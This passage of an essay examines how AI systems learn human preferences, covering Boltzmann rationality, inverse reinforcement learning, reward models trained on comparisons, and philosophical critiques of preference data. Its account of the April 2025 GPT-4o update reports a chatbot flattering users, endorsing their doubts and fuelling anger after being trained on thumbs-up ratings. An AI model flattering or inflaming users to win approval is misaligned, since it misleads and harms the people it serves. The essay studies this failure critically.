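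5. The assistant then uses this function to choose its own actions, such as ordering tea when Nora is ill.

The usual assumption in the third step is Boltzmann rationality, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Under this assumption, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected reward), where β measures how reliably the person picks what she wants most. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she gets closer to always choosing the best option.

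Suppose that when tea and coffee are equally easy to get, Nora chooses tea nine times out of ten. The odds are 9 to 1, so β multiplied by the difference in reward must equal ln 9, or about 2.2. Tea is then worth about 2.2 more than coffee to her if β is 1, but only about 1.1 more if β is 2. From these choices alone, the assistant can't tell whether she strongly prefers tea and chooses carelessly or moderately prefers it and chooses carefully.

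People also act on beliefs. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, imagines a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. A system that models his beliefs as well as his wants can use other information, such as his hatred of anchovies, to infer that he made a mistake. But it must already have learned that he hates them.

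### Wants and errors look alike

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, recognised that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a function that gives every outcome a reward of zero fits whatever a person does, because every action earns the same reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), showed that the problem is much worse if people make mistakes. What a person does depends on what she wants and on how she gets from her wants to her actions, including any errors she makes on the way. Nora's tea drinking then has at least three explanations:

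- She wants tea and is good at getting what she wants.
- She wants to avoid tea and always does the opposite of what would satisfy her.
- She wants nothing at all, and just has a fixed habit for each situation.

All three explanations can predict the same actions in every situation, so the assistant wouldn't learn which is right by recording more mornings. Under the second explanation, β in the Boltzmann formula is −1 instead of 1, and tea's advantage is −2.2 instead of 2.2. Their product is still 2.2, so the formula still predicts that Nora chooses tea nine times out of ten. But an assistant that accepted this explanation would try to help her by hiding the tea.

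Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out the idea that Nora defeats all her own wishes, because two minus signs add almost nothing to an explanation's length. Preferring simplicity may even favor a false explanation. The right account of Sally, who wants to give up smoking, has to describe both her wish to stop and the cravings that get in its way, so it is longer than an account that says she does whatever she wants.

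Later researchers have accepted the result and looked for assumptions to add. Designers could give the system a list of known human biases, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the list may leave out important ones. Rohin Shah and colleagues suggested in 2019 that the system could learn people's biases along with their preferences. It must then assume some limit on the kinds of error people can make, or it may again conclude that Nora hates tea.

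In daily life we can usually work out what other people want, because we assume that they mostly want food, company and freedom from pain, and mostly know how to get them. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that nobody can extract these assumptions from behaviour alone, but the assumptions may still be true, and machines may still be able to use them. A language model trained on human writing presumably learns many of them, which would help it to avoid absurd conclusions about Nora. But it would also learn our mistakes. If most writers assumed that women like Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln, were content with their work, the model might learn that too.

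### Training on comparisons

The companies that build chatbots rely heavily on a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of how it begins, with a model that has already learned to predict text. The method then usually works as follows:

1. Developers train the model further on examples of ideal answers.
2. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the one she prefers.
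3. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score.
4. They adjust the first model so that its answers get higher scores.

The method is attractive because people can often judge something they couldn't do themselves. Nearly everyone can recognise a backflip, for example, though few people could do one or program one. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, mention a simulated system that learned to do a backflip from about a thousand human judgements of which of two attempts looked more like one.

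The third step usually relies on a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If answer A has the score rA and answer B has the score rB, the probability that a person prefers A is:

P(A over B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β set to 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. Now suppose that people choose a flattering answer over an accurate one 75% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1, so:

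exp(rA − rB) = 3, and rA − rB = ln 3 ≈ 1.1

Flattery gains about 1.1 units of reward when 75% of people prefer it. A sound proof would gain the same amount over a faulty one if 75% of people preferred it, so the size of the gain doesn't show whether the preference is correct.

The score also doesn't show who disagreed. The gap is 1.1 whether everyone prefers flattery three times out of four, or three-quarters of people always prefer it and the rest never do. In the second case, a different chatbot would serve a quarter of the users better. Smart and colleagues cite several researchers who complain that current methods treat people's preferences as if they were all alike and never changed.

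The fourth step can then turn a moderate preference into a nearly universal habit. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts too far from its earlier behaviour. Suppose the model was originally as likely to flatter as to be accurate. If the penalty has a weight of 1, the best-scoring policy flatters three times out of four, which is how often people chose flattery. But if the weight is 0.1, the odds of flattery become 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1, so the trained model would almost never be accurate.

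### Flattery and anger in practice

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week and that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

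Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's later, more detailed explanation. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI said that these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers found the model slightly "off" before its release. But OpenAI had also run A/B tests, in which different users get different versions, and went ahead because users liked the new one. This was a poor reason to dismiss the testers, because the A/B tests were likely to share the weakness of the thumbs-up ratings. Someone who gives flattery a thumbs-up will probably also prefer the more flattering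 version.

OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, not reporting a controlled experiment, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the feedback buttons. But its account suggests that approval was better evidence of some things than of others. People press thumbs-down when an answer is rude or the code doesn't run. They are less likely to when an answer praises a bad business plan, because they may not find out for months that the plan was bad.

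Social media companies have used people's responses in a similar way for much longer. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's algorithm, which favoured posts that users were likely to click on, like or reply to. About 800 users rated posts the algorithm had picked for them and posts they would have seen in a feed that put the newest first. Among the political posts, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% in the newest-first feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 38%. Yet users did not say they preferred the political posts the algorithm had picked.

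The audit by Milli and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that what people say they want is correct and their clicks are a mistake. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced anger and hostility, but it also risked showing people mainly their own side's opinions. A user may sincerely say that she wants to see posts she agrees with and still be worse informed for getting them. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a large body of research on the gap between what people say and what they do. The gap shows that at least one of the two is an unreliable guide to what they value, but it doesn't show which.

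### If developers knew every preference exactly

If developers solved all these problems, their system could identify exactly what each of us prefers and how strongly, without ever confusing a want with a slip. Its data would then show that most people prefer the flattering answer, but not whether that answer is better.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asks why people's revealed preferences should have any authority over what an AI system does. He gives three reasons for doubt. People prefer things that harm them, because of ignorance, addiction or impatience. They have preferences about how others behave, including in private, and some want others to suffer. They may also want little because they have never had much. Gabriel adds that people reveal preferences only about choices they face, so the data are thinnest for rare events such as emergencies, where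 a mistake could matter most. He concludes that learning from people's existing choices is not enough to make AI ethical, because those choices could be mistaken.

Developers could aim instead for what people would want if they were rational and informed. Gabriel objects that developers would then have to correct the preferences they observe, and that a fully informed person might still want to harm herself or others. He sees more merit in aiming for people's well-being, but what is in one person's interest may be unjust to someone else, as when a thief benefits from stealing.

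Gabriel favours principles that cover both well-being and justice, but he says developers can only align a system with beliefs about value, not directly with value itself. Since people's beliefs differ, he thinks the main task is to find a fair way to choose principles that people with different outlooks could endorse. This is a sensible response to disagreement, but a fair procedure can select a false principle, just as a fair trial can convict an innocent person. Anyone who wants to know what is good, and not only what a machine may legitimately do, will need more than a fair procedure.

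Despite these failings, preference learning has an advantage in that developers can observe what people choose, whereas nobody can observe well-being or justice in the same way. Dale and Saad note that social scientists have established methods for measuring preferences and that computer scientists have techniques for extracting them from data. They also warn that an easily measured target may still be the wrong one.

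Preference learning also respects people's own judgement. A developer who overrules the 75% of people who prefer an answer must claim to know better, though they may know things about their lives that he doesn't. What he calls flattery may be encouragement that a nervous beginner needs. He may also have interests of his own, such as keeping users on the site. Dale and Saad think it may be fine to align a personal assistant with its owner's preferences if the assistant can significantly affect only her. They reject the same approach for a system that could shape the whole future of humanity.

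However, we can respect people's judgement without thinking that they are right. A waiter brings customers what they order without concluding that they have chosen the best dish. Similarly, an assistant may do as Nora asks because the decision is hers. This approach works less well when a system has to act without instructions or serve many people who want different things. The system then has to estimate what would be good for them, and their preferences are only part of the evidence.

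### Preferences with their reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so preferences are not basic. A woman comparing a well-paid job with an interesting one may have no preference until she has thought about what each would mean for her family, and she may never find a common scale for pay and interesting work. If a system records only that she took the well-paid job, it loses the reasons and values behind her decision. A reward function also forces her options into a single order, even if she thinks some of them can't be ranked.

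They recommend that an AI system follow standards suited to its role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and that everyone affected negotiate these standards. On this approach, a chatbot that flatters people is a bad assistant even if they enjoy it. The negotiators could also be mistaken, and could share the same weakness for praise, but they would be judging a general rule rather than reacting to praise for their own work. Many people who enjoy flattery would presumably agree that an adviser shouldn't flatter, just as a smoker who craves a cigarette may prefer not to smoke.

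*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism of preference data, that a choice may express a lasting value but may also result from addiction, a passing fad or pressure from others. If someone puts his career before his relationships, the data look the same whether he is ambitious or his family has pushed him. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which would separate people's values from these other influences and record how one value supports another. For example, an assistant giving someone health advice might find out that she cares more about vitality and joy than about living as long as possible.

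Edelman and colleagues concede that this work is still mostly theoretical, with few working systems. They also have to decide what counts as a value, and they include love and responsibility but filter out such things as tastes and addictions. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about what is worth caring about, and a system can't learn it from the preference data it is supposed to filter. They criticise economists for relying on such judgements without admitting it when they repair choice data, and they propose making the judgements openly.

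De Font-Reaulx shows in more detail what a system could do with reasons. His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. In his model, the value she places on something is whatever value it has for her in itself, plus the difference she thinks it makes to other things she cares about. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that flu is worth −100 to her, and that she thinks a vaccine would reduce her risk of catching it from 10% to 4%. If she doesn't care about being vaccinated for its own sake, the vaccine is worth:

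(−100 × 0.04) − (−100 × 0.10) = 6

De Font-Reaulx mainly wants to explain how a system could predict preferences that people have never shown. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten other things the cousin cares about. The model can also help find errors. Suppose Miriam thinks that eating garlic would reduce her risk just as much. She will value garlic at 6 as well, and a system that stored only the totals would treat the two preferences alike. If it also stored her reasons, it could compare them with medical evidence. If garlic doesn't affect her risk, its real contribution is 0.

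What the system should do next is a separate question. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke if he wants to only because he falsely believes that smoking is almost harmless. The model also can't check what Miriam cares about for its own sake, because it has nothing further to compare that with.

### Learning what to want in the end

One old line of argument implies that no system, human or artificial, could ever learn what to want for its own sake. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, adapts it from Aristotle and Hume:

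1. To learn is to adjust something in response to a measure of error, which compares how things are with how they should be.
2. So to learn a final goal, meaning one that a system pursues for its own sake, would be to adjust it against some standard of success.
3. But then the system is really pursuing that standard, and the supposed final goal is only a means to it.
4. So no system can learn a final goal.

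AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to value its queen more than its knights. But it valued the queen only as a means to winning and would sacrifice it if that led to a win. Nothing in its training could have taught it to value anything other than winning for its own sake.

Petersen replies that a final goal can be so abstract that a system has to find out what it involves. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a system's goal is to realise whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. The system can revise its estimate of what is in the envelope without changing its goal. People may be in a similar position. When Dickens's Scrooge gives up hoarding money and starts spreading good cheer, we could say that he always wanted to be happy and has learned what happiness requires.

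Petersen suggests building an abstract goal out of many simple ones. If a system's only goal were to produce visible smiles, it might fill the universe with tiny smiley faces, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warned. If laughter, contented sighs, reports of happiness and the absence of coercion also counted, the system might have to work out what these have in common. Petersen admits that the right mixture would be hard to find, and that with a very powerful system there might be only one attempt. The GPT-4o update suggests a further danger, that several signals can all be positive because of something that has little to do with the user's good. Flattery, for example, may lead her to smile, report that she is happy and press thumbs-up.

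The perceptual view allows another reply to the argument, though Petersen doesn't use it. The argument's first step assumes that every error is a failure to meet a goal, but an appearance can also be wrong about its object. A stick in water looks bent, for example, and we can correct for that without appealing to a more basic goal. If desires are appearances of value, someone could correct even a desire for something as an end by comparing it with her other desires, her enjoyment and her considered beliefs. This comparison helps only if some of them are accurate. Developers who wanted a machine to do the same would still have to decide what it should count as a correction.

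John Wentworth and David Lorell, who write about the theory of AI alignment, also think that people learn about their own values. In *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, they distinguish learning from learning about something. A system learns if its behaviour adapts to its surroundings, but it learns about something only if it represents that thing and improves the representation. A chatbot that flatters users more after every thumbs-up has learned in the first sense, even if it represents nothing about what is good for them.

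On Wentworth and Lorell's account, the brain treats its own reward signals as evidence of what a person values. Suppose someone feels disgust at the thought of eating escamoles, a Mexican dish of ant larvae. He may take this as evidence that he would not value the dish. But knowing that he recoils from putting any insect in his mouth would be an undercutting defeater, because he could attribute the disgust to that general aversion and conclude much less about whether he would value escamoles.

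When people revise what they want, it is unclear what they are learning about. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, by Wentworth and Lorell, calls human values "fictional", in the sense that we can learn about them only through reward signals, as we can learn about Harry Potter only from pages and screens. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, accepts that people's desires shift as they think and learn, but doubts that they gradually converge on anything we could call their values. If Byrnes is right, a teenager who gives up his first grand theory of life may have changed his values rather than discovered them. Wentworth and Lorell could still say that the brain works as if there were something to discover. Even if desires do converge, a person who came to know what he valued would have learned a fact about himself, and he might still value the wrong things.

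### Treating preferences as fallible evidence

If preferences are only fallible evidence of value, a system that learns from them should first ask what caused them. Edelman and colleagues propose separating values from pressure and addiction, but they don't describe the following test, which is an inference from the reward formula. Suppose developers add the same praise to both answers, so that they differ only in accuracy, and people now choose the accurate one 60% of the time. Accuracy is then worth ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.4. In the original comparison, the flattering answer won by 1.1 despite being less accurate. So if the effects of praise and accuracy simply add up, praise is worth about 1.5:

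| What differed between the answers | What people chose | Gap in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Praise and accuracy | The flattering answer, 75% of the time | 1.1 in favour of flattery |
| Accuracy only | The accurate answer, 60% of the time | 0.4 in favour of accuracy |
| Praise only | Inferred from the other two | 1.5 in favour of praise |

Developers could now reward accuracy but not praise. But they would need a reason to think that praise distorts people's judgement, and the table doesn't provide one. Praise may be part of what makes an answer good for the nervous beginner.

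A careful learner would also discount errors that many people share. This is also an inference, but OpenAI's A/B tests illustrate why it is needed. If 1,000 people each make one comparison and 750 choose flattery, statisticians can be fairly sure that the true figure is between 72% and 78%. With 100,000 people, the range would shrink to less than a percentage point. But if everyone has the same weakness for praise, the extra 99,000 choices would add no evidence that flattery is good. It would be more useful to ask people who are likely to make different errors, such as experts on the subject, or the same users a month after they took the advice.

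Critics of preference learning propose asking people for their reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want systems to represent how reasons shape people's preferences, and Edelman and colleagues want them to represent how people justify their values. If a user says that she chose an answer because it was kind about her poem, the system learns something it didn't learn from her click. But people can also invent reasons after the fact, so the reasons they give may not be what caused their choices.

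Finally, a learner could stay uncertain about what is good. Bostrom proposed a system that gives a weight to each of many possible reward functions and acts on the weighted average. Suppose the system gives a 60% chance to the view that people are right to prefer the flattering answer, which is then better by 1.1. It gives a 40% chance to the view that praise has misled them, and that the accurate answer is better by 2. The expected advantage of flattery is:

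0.6 × 1.1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.14

So the machine should lean slightly towards accuracy, although it assigns a higher probability to people being right than wrong. These numbers are invented, and using them requires assuming that the two views measure value on the same scale, which is controversial.

Dale and Saad give a different reason for caution. If evolution shaped our values without regard to the truth, as Street argues, a system that learns from human behaviour or feedback will inherit any resulting errors. But a powerful system that came across such arguments might also be persuaded by a bad one to abandon good values. They think it is safer for the system to revise its values too little than too much, as long as people can correct it later. They suggest giving power to a group of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. This would protect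 people from errors peculiar to one system, but less so from errors that all the systems had learned from the same human preferences.
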